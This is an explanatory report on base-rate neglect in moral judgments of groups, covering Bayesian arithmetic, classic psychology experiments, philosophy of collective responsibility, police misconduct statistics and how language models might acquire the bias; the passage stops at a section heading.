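# Base-rate neglect in language models' moral judgments of whole groups

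## What does it mean to judge a whole group by its extreme cases?

Base-rate neglect is an error in reasoning about probability in which people focus on a specific case and give too little weight to the base rate, which is how common a trait or an act is in the whole population. Psychologists have studied the error since at least the early 1970s, mostly with puzzles about one person or one event. People make a related mistake when they condemn a profession, a religion, a government agency or humanity itself because of a few shocking cases, without asking how many members never did anything of the kind. A few admirable members can also lead people to excuse a group in which misconduct is common.

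People now put such questions to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from human writing, and people tend to write about unusual cases, so the models may make the same mistake. No well-known benchmark tests for exactly this mistake, and most of the evidence comes from tests of related abilities.

In this report, an extreme example is a vivid, unusual case of very bad or very good conduct by a member of a group. A prevalence estimate is a stated guess at the share of a group that has a trait or does an act. A group verdict is a moral judgment about a group, an institution or humanity as a whole.

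### Bayes' rule and the lawyer and engineer problem

Bayes' rule fixes how much weight a base rate deserves. In words: the odds that a claim is true after some evidence comes in equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. As a formula, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

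P(H) is the prior, the probability of the claim before the evidence. For someone picked at random from a group, the prior is the base rate. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the claim is true. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the claim given the evidence.

A puzzle in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1972) illustrates the rule. In a certain city, 85% of the cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab causes a hit-and-run accident at night, and a witness who identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time says it was Green. The prior odds of Green are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 4, so the posterior odds are 60 to 85, or a chance of about 41%. The median answer among 35 people was 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy but ignores the mix of cabs.

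Kahneman and Tversky's lawyer and engineer study, which became part of a 1973 journal article, is the classic demonstration of base-rate neglect. They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and showed them five, supposedly picked at random. Another 86 people read the same five descriptions but were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. In each group, half the people estimated the probability that each man was an engineer, and half the probability that he was a lawyer. They were offered a bonus for coming close to the estimates of a panel of experts. Which question people answered made no difference, so Kahneman and Tversky reported all the results as probabilities of being an engineer. One of the men, Jack, was 45, careful and conservative, took no interest in politics, and liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

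The answers can be checked without knowing how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering. That likelihood ratio is the same for both sets of readers, so it cancels when one set's odds are divided by the other's. This leaves the ratio of the prior odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), which Tversky and Kahneman give as 5.44 in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). A description that people rate at 50% when engineers are the minority should therefore get about 84% when engineers are the majority. The actual averages were 50% and 55%. The difference was statistically significant, so people did not ignore the prior altogether, but they gave it very little weight.

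The participants also understood base rates. When asked about a man they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% or 70%, depending on the condition. Kahneman and Tversky also described a man named Dick as able, motivated and well liked by his colleagues, which they intended to reveal nothing about his job. The median answer for Dick was 50% in both conditions, so participants ignored the base rate when given a description, even an uninformative one.

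Kahneman and Tversky's explanation was that people judge probability by resemblance. If Jack sounds like an engineer, people conclude that he probably is one. They called this representativeness, meaning how typical a trait seems of one group compared with another, whatever its actual frequency. In a companion study, 114 graduate students ranked nine fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying each. Their rankings correlated at 0.97 with other people's ratings of how much Tom resembled students in each field, and at −0.65 with estimates of how many students each field had. Kahneman and Tversky expected base rates to count for more when people have no clear stereotype to use, as in guessing who will win a fellowship, but people usually do have stereotypes of the groups they make sweeping moral judgments about.

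### From the case to the group

In the lawyer and engineer problem, people know the make-up of the group and must judge an individual, whereas in a sweeping moral judgment they know some individuals and must judge the group. Experiments show that people generalize readily, even from a member they know to be atypical. To judge the group well, they need to find out the base rate and take it into account. They may overestimate how common the conduct is, or they may know the right figure and ignore it when they reach a verdict.

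The overestimate often starts with selection bias, the distortion that arises when the cases people see are not a random sample of the group. In an invented profession with 100,000 members, 100 have stolen from a client. Reporters cover half of the thieves and 1 in 2,000 of the other members, for winning a prize or retiring after fifty years.

| | Members | Members in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 50 |
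| Others | 99,900 | about 50 |
| Offenders as a share of the total | 0.1% | about 50% |

Suppose one in 1,000 members of a profession steals, and a thief is 1,000 times as likely as any other member to make the news. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a member is a thief rise from 1 to 999 for the whole profession to about 1 to 1 for members in the news. About half the members in the news are therefore thieves. A reader who treats the reports as a fair sample of the profession will conclude that half of all members steal, which overstates the true rate by a factor of 500, even though every report is true.

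To recover the base rate, the reader would have to divide the odds in the reports by 1,000, and readers seldom know that factor. Another year of similar coverage doubles the number of stories but leaves the share at half, so the reader only becomes more confident in a false figure. In *Beware of samples!* (2000), Klaus Fiedler argues that people lack the ability to notice and correct for such constraints on their samples, and he offers this as an alternative explanation for several known biases, including base-rate neglect.

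Fiedler's samples can come from memory as well as from the world, and memory is selective too. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They played recordings of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Listeners recalled an average of 12.3 of the very famous names and 8.4 of the others. Of 99 people asked which sex appeared more often, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the very famous names. If stories of theft were as memorable as the very famous names, the newspaper reader would remember about 32 thieves and 21 honest members, and the apparent share of thieves would rise from half to three in five.

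The same arithmetic can hide real wrongdoing. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 members steal but conceal it well. Reporters find 1 in 2,000 of them, while the profession's press office gets 1 in 80 of the honest members into the paper for charity work. The paper then runs 10 stories about thieves and 1,000 about benefactors. A reader who judges by these stories thinks 1% of the profession steals, when 20% does, and acquits it on the same bad grounds, an error that judging groups more leniently would not correct.

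### How common, how bad, and what the group deserves

Calling a profession rotten implies something about how common misconduct is in it, how bad that misconduct is, and what the profession as a whole deserves. Bayes' rule applies only to the claim about how common the misconduct is.

If 1 in 1,000 members of a group offend, our judgment should still depend on whether they pad their expenses or kill their patients. It should also depend on other facts, such as whether the group's leaders knew about the offenders and protected them. Someone who knows that only 0.1% of members offended, and condemns the leaders for the cover-up, has not neglected the base rate. The error is to infer how common an offense is from how horrifying one case was, moving from "this was monstrous" to "they are like that". People make the opposite, lenient error when they assume that rare conduct cannot disgrace an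 institution, even one that shielded the offenders.

Someone testing a person or a model can check a prevalence estimate against records, but not a verdict on a group. They can't treat a harsh verdict as evidence of error without knowing the reasons behind it.

### How a language model could acquire the error

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model (a network with a very large number of adjustable parameters) predicts the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next word more probable. Some developers add mid-training, a shorter stage on more carefully chosen text. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner and values. It commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with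 good answers. Later steps may use pairs of answers, one marked as better, or rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed, while the prompt (the question and any accompanying documents or search results) changes from one conversation to the next.

The error could come from the training text, post-training or the prompt. The evidence for these three hypotheses is indirect, since it comes from work on topics such as word associations, colours and repeated choices, and none of that work measures moral judgments of groups.

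**The training text.** In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), Gordon and Van Durme introduced the term "reporting bias" for the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. In roughly a trillion words of web text from about 2006, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. Plane crashes were mentioned more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although the United States had 83 plane crashes and 101,474 motorcycle crashes in 2006. That is about 7,300 mentions per plane crash and fewer than three per motorcycle crash. The comparison is crude because the text also covers other years and countries, but the imbalance is at least as large as the invented reporters' 1,000 to 1. Reporting bias can also make things look better than they are. The phrase "won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost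 the race".

It is less clear whether models absorb this distortion or correct for it. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, compared three early models with published statistics on what people do in a lifetime. The models' scores were further from the real frequencies than raw word counts were, and one model trained on web text overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, found that much larger models did better in a narrower test about the typical colours of objects. Colour may be an easy case, though. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that "yellow" means much the same on a banana as on anything else, so a model trained on captioned images can fill the gap from other examples. Such models struggle with kinds of reasoning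 that captions rarely express. Learning that most police officers or priests have uneventful working days may be closer to this harder case.

The evidence that models learn associations with groups from their training text is better. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models paired sentences, such as one calling Italy's people lazy and one calling them diligent, and recorded which sentence each model assigned a higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotypes formed in about the first 7% of pre-training and then held roughly steady through post-training. The preference was stronger where the stereotyped words occurred together more often in the training text. This correlation doesn't establish that the text caused the preference, and a model that assigns the "lazy" sentence a higher probability could still give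 a sensible estimate of how common laziness is when asked.

Post-training could make a model's judgments of groups harsher or milder. If raters favor agreement, the model may learn to echo an indignant user. If developers penalize harsh generalizations, it may overcorrect and become too charitable or hedge too much. Earlier findings on other biases are mixed. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) summarizes work in which some human-like errors weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while instruction fine-tuning introduced new errors in other models.

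Pre-training seems to shape a model's overall pattern of biases more than fine-tuning does. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, took two pre-trained models, fine-tuned each on the other's instruction data, and scored the results on 32 cognitive biases. Models that shared their pre-training resembled each other more than models that shared their fine-tuning data. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, found a compatible pattern when they asked a model thousands of questions like "choose a random butterfly". During post-training, favourite answers that survived a rewording of the question rose only from 9.8% of questions to 12.6%, while favourites tied to one wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. Nobody has shown that moral verdicts follow the same pattern, but if they do, a fair-minded answer learned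 in post-training might disappear when a user rephrases the question.

Post-training may also make a model more consistent without making it more accurate. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) used models in place of human annotators and found that post-trained models varied less than their pre-trained counterparts but had a larger average error. For one pair of 14-billion-parameter models, the average error rose from 0.017 to 0.092.

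The bias may come from the prompt. A user who pastes in three articles about criminal priests and asks what to make of the clergy has given the model a biased sample, and a model that searches the web may collect one itself. *CogBias* (2026) cites earlier work in which salient but irrelevant context easily distracted models, and in which models that look up documents favoured striking but misleading passages. If the prompt is the source of the bias, the model's stored knowledge may be sound, and the same model might estimate prevalence well without the articles. Some shift in the estimate toward the articles is still justified, however, particularly when the model has little other information about the group. How far the estimate should move depends on how the user got the articles, which users rarely mention.

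## When is a harsh verdict on a group a mistake?

A few shocking cases can justify a harsh verdict on a group, so a person or model that reaches one has not necessarily neglected the base rate. Rare acts may do most of the harm a group causes, and a single scandal can be good evidence about how leaders run an institution. In other cases, an equally shocking story gives almost no support for a harsh verdict. Telling these cases apart requires doing some arithmetic and deciding exactly who or what the verdict is about.

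### Rare acts that do most of the harm

Suppose 1% of the members of group A each do 1 unit of harm, and 0.01% of the members of group B each do 1,000 units. The average harm per member is the share of offenders multiplied by the harm each offender does:

Group A: 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Group B: 0.0001 × 1,000 = 0.1

A member of group A is 100 times as likely to be an offender as a member of group B, but B does ten times as much harm per member. If each group has 10,000 members, A has 100 petty offenders, and B has one offender who does ten times as much harm as all 100 combined. A regulator with time to watch only one group should probably watch B, even though almost everyone in it is harmless.

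Ordinary experience is a poor guide to a group like B. Someone who meets 1,000 of its members at random has about a 90% chance of meeting no offender, and may conclude that the group does no harm. The extreme example contains information that those meetings leave out, so dismissing it as unrepresentative would be the lenient error.

Frequency still matters. If 1 in 100,000 members of B were offenders, instead of 1 in 10,000, the two groups would do equal harm per member. If offenders were rarer still, B would do less. A news story about one of these offenders would read the same in every case.

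Arithmetic can't settle whether a verdict on humanity should depend on the typical person or the total harm. Svoboda (2022), in *A Philosophical Defense of Misanthropy*, argues that humans in general are morally bad, and relies on neither standard alone. He claims that humans have committed many atrocities and still do, that a great many people carried out or enabled them, and that many people do not take morality seriously. He refuses to add up the good and the harm, because he knows of no reasonable way to measure a murder against an act of charity. Instead he proposes an "Asymmetry Thesis" that, other things being equal, something morally bad counts for significantly more than something morally good. He points out that we harshly judge a man who repeatedly abuses children, even if the man's charitable work has saved many lives.

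That example concerns one man who did both things. In a population, the abuser and the donor are usually different people, and holding the abuser's acts against the donor requires a further argument. Without one, the Asymmetry Thesis would imply a harsh verdict on every large group, since every large group contains some terrible conduct. Svoboda tries to fill this gap by claiming that a great many people took part, but a great many people can still be a small share of a population. Ten million perpetrators, for example, would be about 0.1% of the people now alive.

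Svoboda's argument from factory farming is better on this point. People slaughter billions of animals a year, many after great suffering, and he notes that nearly everyone in rich countries eats the products. If eating them is a serious wrong, then wrongdoing is common, and someone who condemns humanity for it is not generalizing from extreme examples. Opponents have to dispute the premise that eating these products is seriously wrong.

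Kidd (2021), in *Varieties of Philosophical Misanthropy*, sets a similar condition, which he takes from the philosopher David Cooper. Defenders of humanity often admit humanity's failings but confine them to a few psychopaths, or to unusual conditions such as civil war. Kidd calls these confinement strategies. To answer them, a misanthrope has to show that the failings are ubiquitous and entrenched, meaning that they occur almost everywhere and ordinary ways of life depend on them. A list of atrocities is not enough to show either. Kidd's misanthrope condemns the collective but can still admire individuals, as Jonathan Swift did when he wrote that he detested "that animal called man" but loved John, Peter and Thomas.

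"Most people are cruel" and "humanity causes enormous suffering" are different claims, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the other. It is a mistake to cite the total harm as proof that most people are cruel, or to argue that the total must be small because most people are decent.

### When one scandal is strong evidence

Suppose that 5% of institutions of some kind tolerate serious misconduct by their staff. Over ten years, 40% of the tolerant institutions have a public scandal, compared with 2% of the others. Out of 1,000 institutions, 50 are tolerant, and 20 of those have a scandal. Of the other 950, 19 have one. So 20 of the 39 institutions with a scandal, or about 51%, are tolerant.

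In Bayes' rule, the prior odds are 5 to 95 and the likelihood ratio is 40% divided by 2%, or 20. A single case therefore raises the probability from 5% to 51%, even with the base rate fully taken into account. The 51% is the probability that the institution tolerates misconduct, not the share of its staff who offend. Because it is close to an even chance, there is good reason to investigate the institution but little reason to condemn it.

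The answer depends heavily on the 2% scandal rate for well-run institutions. An organization with hundreds of thousands of employees will probably have a scandal eventually, however well its leaders run it. If 30% of well-run institutions had a scandal within ten years, the probability that an institution with a scandal tolerates wrongdoing would be only about 7%. This is why the details of a scandal matter more than how horrifying it is. Managers who ignore complaints or quietly move an offender to another post are much more common in tolerant institutions, but a crime may be just as gruesome in either kind.

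A second, independent scandal with the same likelihood ratio would raise the probability from 51% to about 95%, but another newspaper's account of the first scandal would leave it at 51%.

By the same numbers, a clean record is weak evidence against toleration. Of the 50 tolerant institutions, 30 get through the ten years without a scandal, so a clean record lowers the probability of toleration only from 5% to about 3%.

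A nationality is a very different case. In a country of 50 million people, a murder rate of 1 per 100,000 produces 500 murders a year, and a rate of 2 per 100,000 produces 1,000. At either rate, at least one murder will almost certainly be gruesome enough to make the news. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the story gives readers almost no help in deciding which rate is right. A nationality also has no managers whose response to complaints could serve as evidence. The country's government does, and a scandal there may be strong evidence about the government.

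### Which groups can deserve blame?

Philosophers draw a similar line when they ask which groups can be morally responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), Peter French distinguishes aggregates, which are mere collections of people, from conglomerates, which are organizations with an identity beyond that of their current members. A conglomerate has procedures for making decisions, enforces standards of conduct on its members, and gives some of them defined powers. Most philosophers who defend collective responsibility apply it to conglomerates and not aggregates.

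List (2019), building on his work with Philip Pettit, argues in *Group Responsibility* that a group is fit to bear responsibility only if it can make moral judgments about its choices and act on them, has access to the relevant information, and controls what it does. His example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the operating company was sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks an organized company can bear the blame itself. In a freak stampede where no pedestrian or official did anything wrong, he sees no one to blame, because the crowd is too unorganized to bear responsibility itself. He concedes that wanting someone to blame does not prove that a company can be blameworthy.

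Critics deny that a group can itself be morally at fault. The philosopher H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" in 1948 because he held that only individuals are morally guilty. R. S. Downie argued that collectives make no moral choices and so have no moral faults. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, List and Pettit's account leaves open how a group, as distinct from its members, could control what it does.

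If Downie is right, "the company is to blame" can only be shorthand for claims about its managers and staff, whereas if List is right, it is a claim about the company's own decisions. Either way, someone judging an institution needs evidence about how people made decisions there, and one employee's crime is not enough.

Blaming a group also doesn't settle whether its individual members are to blame. Gilbert (2011), in *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility*, holds that people act together when they jointly commit themselves to a goal and enough of them act on that commitment. On her account, a group's guilt doesn't imply that any particular member is guilty or innocent, because that depends on what the member did. For example, someone who correctly concludes that a church protected abusers still knows little about whether a particular priest is guilty.

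Joel Feinberg described cases in which all members of a group share a fault but only one of them, through bad luck, causes harm. Suppose every driver at a trucking company works dangerously long hours and one of them kills a pedestrian. Such deaths are rare even though every driver is at fault, so someone who relied on an accurate base rate of deaths would badly underestimate how common the wrongdoing was.

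Some philosophers extend responsibility to unorganized groups. Virginia Held argues that strangers who watch a beating can be responsible, as a group, for failing to organize and stop it. Larry May and others hold that groups such as men or white Americans can in some cases be responsible for oppression because of attitudes their members share. French disagrees because he thinks such groups lack the organization needed for moral agency. Even May's view would not support condemning a nationality for a few crimes, because it bases a group's responsibility on attitudes that many members hold.

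### Judging individuals by their group

People also reason from the group to the individual, and when they do, they sometimes give a base rate too much weight. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) found that people condemn others for base-rate judgments they make themselves. In earlier experiments with a total of 5,138 people, the same researchers studied cases in which a base rate should have no influence.

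In one scenario, a charity invites medical professionals to an event solely according to whether they are doctors or nurses, and doctors are likely to be invited. Since more doctors are men, a man is more likely to get an invitation than a woman if nothing else is known about them. Once the person's profession is known, gender adds nothing:

P(invited | doctor, woman) = P(invited | doctor, man)

Participants rated how likely the charity was to invite particular people, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely). Each participant compared a man and a woman in the same profession, so the two ratings should have been equal. The table gives the average ratings in the first experiment and in a later one with a revised scenario.

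| | Man | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, first experiment | 3.70 | 5.58 |
| Doctor, first experiment | 6.18 | 4.36 |
| Nurse, revised scenario | 4.46 | 4.61 |
| Doctor, revised scenario | 5.76 | 5.51 |

In the first experiment, participants rated female nurses above male nurses and male doctors above female doctors. The high rating for female nurses is odd because the charity seldom invites nurses, which suggests that some participants had misunderstood the task. The researchers repeated the experiment with a comprehension check and got the same pattern. They also found it with race, nationality and age. They called the error base-rate intrusion, which means using a base rate when what is already known about the individual makes it irrelevant.

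The revised scenario nearly removed the error. The researchers cut the statement that more men than women would be invited and the references to which gender usually does which job, and they described each person more distinctly. Making just one or two of these changes reduced the error only somewhat.

These experiments were about invitations, so they bear only indirectly on moral blame. They also required a fact that made the group completely irrelevant, and such facts are rare in everyday life. Still, the error they found differs from the one in the lawyer and engineer problem, where people gave a relevant base rate too little weight. Telling people or models to pay more attention to base rates could correct one error and worsen the other.

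Using a base rate can seem wrong even when the rate is relevant. In *Racial Profiling and Cumulative Injustice*, Mogensen cites a 2004 Gallup poll in which 67% of Americans opposed police using race at all to choose which drivers to pull over. He believes philosophers have yet to fully explain what makes such profiling wrong.

Much of the debate centers on a story from the memoir of John Hope Franklin, a Black American historian. At a club where many of the other Black people present were staff, a woman assumed that Franklin worked there too. *The rational impermissibility of accepting racial generalizations* points out that adding more Black staff to the story can make her assumption as probable as one likes, so a lack of statistical evidence is not an adequate objection to it. The philosopher Tamar Gendler treats the assumption as rational but morally objectionable. On her view, a person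 may have to choose between being accurate and being fair.

Supporters of "moral encroachment" reject that choice. They hold that a belief needs more evidence if it might wrong someone, so the woman's statistics did not justify her belief. Some apply this to degrees of confidence as well as to outright beliefs, which would cover "he is probably staff". Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, defends evidentialism against this view, holding that only evidence and truth bear on whether a belief is justified. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises a different problem. High moral stakes seem to make some racial generalizations easier to justify, so a principle intended to explain what is wrong with racial profiling would support those generalizations.

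With verdicts on institutions, moral stakes can affect the decision without affecting the estimate. If p is the probability that an institution tolerates misconduct, condemning it is the better choice when

p × (cost of a wrongful acquittal) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful condemnation)

If a wrongful condemnation is three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, p must exceed 75% to justify condemnation, so the 51% in the scandal example is too low. If the institution looks after children, a wrongful acquittal might instead be three times as bad as a wrongful condemnation, and the threshold would fall to 25%. An evidentialist can accept this. Someone who applies moral encroachment to degrees of confidence might reply that the 51% itself needs more support when the stakes are high.

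### Criteria for an unjustified verdict

These criteria concern the reasons behind a verdict, and they can also guide the design of tests for models. A harsh verdict on a group is unjustified if the person giving it does any of the following:

- Assumes a prevalence far above what the evidence supports. "The profession is full of thieves" needs more than one thief in 1,000.
- Treats cases that made the news because they were shocking as a fair sample of the group.
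- Relies on evidence that would be about as probable if the verdict were false, such as one gruesome murder in a country of 50 million.
- Infers that many members would commit an act from how terrible the act was.
- Blames the wrong target, for instance every priest for what bishops concealed, or a nationality for what its government did.

"Few officers did this, but the department hid it for ten years" avoids all five errors, provided there is good evidence of the concealment.

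Favourable verdicts need the same scrutiny. The usual excuse for an institution after a scandal is that it has "a few bad apples", which is a claim about prevalence and needs its own evidence. People often cite an estimate that 2% of police officers account for about half of known police misconduct. *How Many Complaints Against Police Officers Can Be Abated* (Chalfin and Kaplan, 2020) explains why such figures mislead. If 1,000 officers receive five complaints between them, at most 0.5% of officers account for all the complaints, even if every officer was equally likely to receive one.

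Chalfin and Kaplan examined 2,566 complaints about the use of force among 11,283 Chicago officers over five years. The 2% of officers with the most complaints accounted for 26.2% of the total. When they assigned the complaints to officers at random, the top 2% still accounted for 18.3%. In a separate simulation, replacing the 10% of officers who had the most force complaints early in their careers with officers from the middle of the range reduced force complaints by only about 6% over ten years.

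None of this shows that most officers misuse force. Some complaints are unfounded, and 84% of the officers had no force complaints. But that 84% is weak evidence of good conduct, because about 80% would have had none if the complaints had been distributed among officers at random, and because many incidents go unreported.

Some police officers are much more likely than others to commit misconduct. In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) used Chicago police records to predict which officers would commit misconduct in the next two years. The 1% with the highest predicted risk were 6.7 times as likely as the average officer to commit misconduct on duty. Yet the top 5% accounted for only about 22% of on-duty misconduct, so most of it came from the other 95%.

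The number of known offenders also depends on which complaints investigators uphold. In the main analysis, on-duty misconduct meant complaints that investigators had upheld, and between 2010 and 2018 they upheld only 3.1% of on-duty complaints. By that measure, 1.9% of officers were involved in on-duty misconduct over a two-year period. Anyone who cites that 1.9% as proof that only a few officers commit misconduct is assuming that the investigations were sound, which critics of a police force often dispute.

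## Why do people judge groups by their worst members?

One memorable person can change how people see a whole group, even when they know the person is unusual. Psychologists have demonstrated this since the late 1970s, but they disagree about the cause. Shocking cases may be easier to remember than ordinary ones, or certain acts may seem typical of certain groups. People may find bad acts more informative than good ones. Some people may see a group as a single actor, and others may reason well enough from a misleading sample. More than one of these explanations could be right, and different experiments support different ones.

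### One person's effect on a group's reputation

Ruth Hamill, Timothy Wilson and Richard Nisbett ran one of the most direct tests of this question in *Insensitivity to Sample Bias* (1980). They gave people a vivid story about a woman on welfare, telling some that she was typical of welfare recipients, others that she was atypical, and the rest nothing about how typical she was. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, a summary for psychology students, the woman abused the welfare system, and the story lowered readers' opinion of welfare whether or not they thought she was typical.

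In a second experiment, people watched an interview with a prison guard who came across as either humane or inhumane. Their view of prison guards in general shifted toward the guard they had watched, and information about how typical he was again made little difference. People who saw the humane guard made the same mistake in the lenient direction, judging the whole profession more favorably because of one man.

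Someone who reads about the woman on welfare may reasonably change their opinion, because the story shows that the system lets such a person collect benefits. But a story about an atypical recipient should change people's opinions less than the same story about a typical one, and it did not. As in the lawyer and engineer study, this comparison between conditions is the evidence of error. The experiment doesn't measure how large the readers' error was, because "atypical" could mean one recipient in five or one in 5,000, and there is no correct opinion of welfare to compare theirs with.

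Eaaron Henderson-King and Nisbett found in 1996 that White participants became more negative toward Black people in general after exposure to one Black person's bad behaviour. A follow-up, *The Impact of a Passing Reference to Race* (Henderson-King, 1999), suggests one way this could happen. Participants heard about an assault by either a Black or a White attacker, and those who heard that the attacker was Black then saw Black people as more alike. This finding concerns how similar group members seem, so it is only indirect evidence about moral judgments. But if one crime makes a group seem more uniform, it also makes the criminal seem more representative of the group.

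### Extreme acts and rare groups

In *From Individual to Group Impressions* (1978), Myron Rothbart and colleagues had participants read about the members of a group, some of whom had committed crimes. The number of criminals was the same for everyone, but some participants read about serious crimes and others about minor ones. Those who read about serious crimes estimated that the group contained more criminals, inferring how common crime was from how serious it was. Zanichelli (2016), in a textbook guide, adds that impressions formed this way don't change when people later meet ordinary members of the group.

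Selection bias can't explain this result, because the participants read about the whole group. Rothbart's explanation was that serious crimes are easier to remember than minor ones, so criminals make up a larger share of the members who come to mind (the availability heuristic).

David Hamilton and Robert Gifford (1976) found that even an act that isn't extreme can distort a group's reputation if both the act and the group are rare. Participants read sentences that each described something a member of Group A or Group B had done. The groups were named with letters to avoid evoking existing stereotypes.

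| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Desirable acts | 18 | 9 |
| Undesirable acts | 8 | 4 |
| Undesirable share | 31% | 31% |

The two groups behaved equally well, but participants overestimated how many of the undesirable acts came from Group B, the smaller group. Psychologists call this an illusory correlation, in which people perceive a link between a group and a kind of behavior when the data show none. When Hamilton and Gifford made the desirable acts rare instead, participants overestimated how many of those came from Group B.

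Hamilton and Gifford thought that a rare act by a member of a rare group stands out twice over, so people remember it especially well. But the result doesn't require a memory that favours striking acts. Suppose a participant begins by assuming that half of any group's acts are bad, and gives that assumption the weight of ten remembered acts, five good and five bad. Adding these to the acts in the table gives the following estimates of the undesirable share:

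Group A: (8 + 5) / (26 + 10) = 36%

Group B: (4 + 5) / (13 + 10) = 39%

Group B now looks worse because the participant has less information about it, so the starting assumption counts for more. If good acts are rare instead, the same arithmetic makes Group B look better. Martin Hilbert proposed a related account in 2012, in which random noise in memory produces the false link.

Later researchers found illusory correlations in primary school children, and also when they replaced people with coloured shapes, so the effect doesn't require prejudice. Expectations seem to matter, though. Mariëtte Berndsen and colleagues (1999) described the groups to some participants as A and B and to others as students who graduated in 1993 or 1994. Participants given the letters were more likely to show the illusion, perhaps because people assume that an experimenter who labels groups A and B has a difference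 in mind.

People don't treat all bad conduct as widespread. In the experiments in *Generic learning mechanisms can drive social inferences*, participants learned what some residents of an imaginary city had done and rated how likely other residents were to do the same. They rated good behaviour as the most common, followed by neutral and then bad behaviour. They also rated an act as more common when more residents had done it, rather than simply counting how often it occurred. That is a sound way to judge prevalence, since one person repeating an act doesn't mean that more people do it.

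### Acts that seem typical of a group

Unlike availability, representativeness can distort judgment even when no examples come to mind. *Everything Is Permitted?* (Gervais, 2014) used representativeness to study what Americans believe about atheists.

In the first of five experiments, 237 adults read about a man who had tortured animals as a child and later killed five homeless people. They then chose which was more probable: that he was a teacher, or that he was a teacher who did not believe in God. For other participants, the second option was a teacher who was Christian, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist or Jewish. The second option is always the wrong answer, because every teacher who does not believe in God is also a teacher:

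P(teacher and atheist) ≤ P(teacher)

People tend to choose the more detailed option when the added detail seems to fit the description, even though that option can't be the more probable one. Psychologists call this the conjunction error, and Gervais used its frequency to measure how well people thought the crime fitted each group. The second experiment repeated the procedure with 211 people and a story about consensual incest between adult siblings. The table gives the share of participants who made the error.

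| Added detail | Serial murder | Incest |
|---|---|---|
| Does not believe in God | 48.6% | 50.0% |
| Christian | 21.1% | 5.1% |
| Muslim | 10.0% | 14.7% |
| Hindu | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Buddhist | 2.6% | 21.1% |
| Jewish | 2.3% | 3.2% |

Much milder acts had the same effect. In the fourth experiment, Gervais compared atheists with gay men, whom many Americans also condemned on moral grounds. The descriptions ranged from cheating at cards to eating human flesh. When the added detail was that the person was an atheist, 31% to 47% of participants made the error, compared with 0% to 15% when it was that the person was gay. The last experiment separated belief from church membership. About 40% made the error for a killer who did not believe in God, and just under 20% for one who did, whether or not he belonged to a church.

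Atheists shared the intuition. Gervais pooled the answers of 163 participants who called themselves atheists and rated their belief in God at zero. Their odds of making the error were about 4.5 times as high when judging atheists as when judging other groups. Hostility toward an out-group can't easily explain why they made this error about their own group.

In these experiments, participants judge which group a wrongdoer probably belongs to. Judging a group requires estimating what share of its members do wrong, which can be very different. Suppose a country has 10 million atheists and 1,000 serial killers, all of whom are atheists. Even then, only 1 atheist in 10,000 is a serial killer. Gervais suggests that people who keep assuming that wrongdoers are atheists may come to believe that immorality is widespread among atheists. His experiments don't test that step, so they provide only indirect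 evidence about how people judge groups.

### Why one bad act outweighs many good ones

John Skowronski and Donal Carlston argued in 1989 that people give bad acts extra weight because bad acts are more informative about character than good ones. Even dishonest people behave honestly most of the time, so an honest act is weaker evidence of character than a theft, which honest people seldom commit.

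Suppose a dishonest employee has a 20% chance of stealing in any month, and an honest one a 1% chance. A theft multiplies the odds that an employee is dishonest by 20. A month without a theft is 99% likely for an honest employee and 80% likely for a dishonest one, so it multiplies the odds that the employee is honest by only about 1.24. It takes about 14 months without a theft to offset one theft, so an employer who distrusts someone after a single theft is reasoning well.

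People make a mistake when they give a bad act as much weight in judging a group as in judging the member who did it. A theft is strong evidence about the thief, but not about the thief's colleagues, who have their own records.

Skowronski and Carlston thought the pattern reverses for ability, where the best performance is the most informative. A chess master can play badly when tired, but a poor player can't produce a brilliant game. A group may therefore get too much credit for one famous genius, just as it gets too much blame for one famous murderer.

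### Groups that look alike from outside

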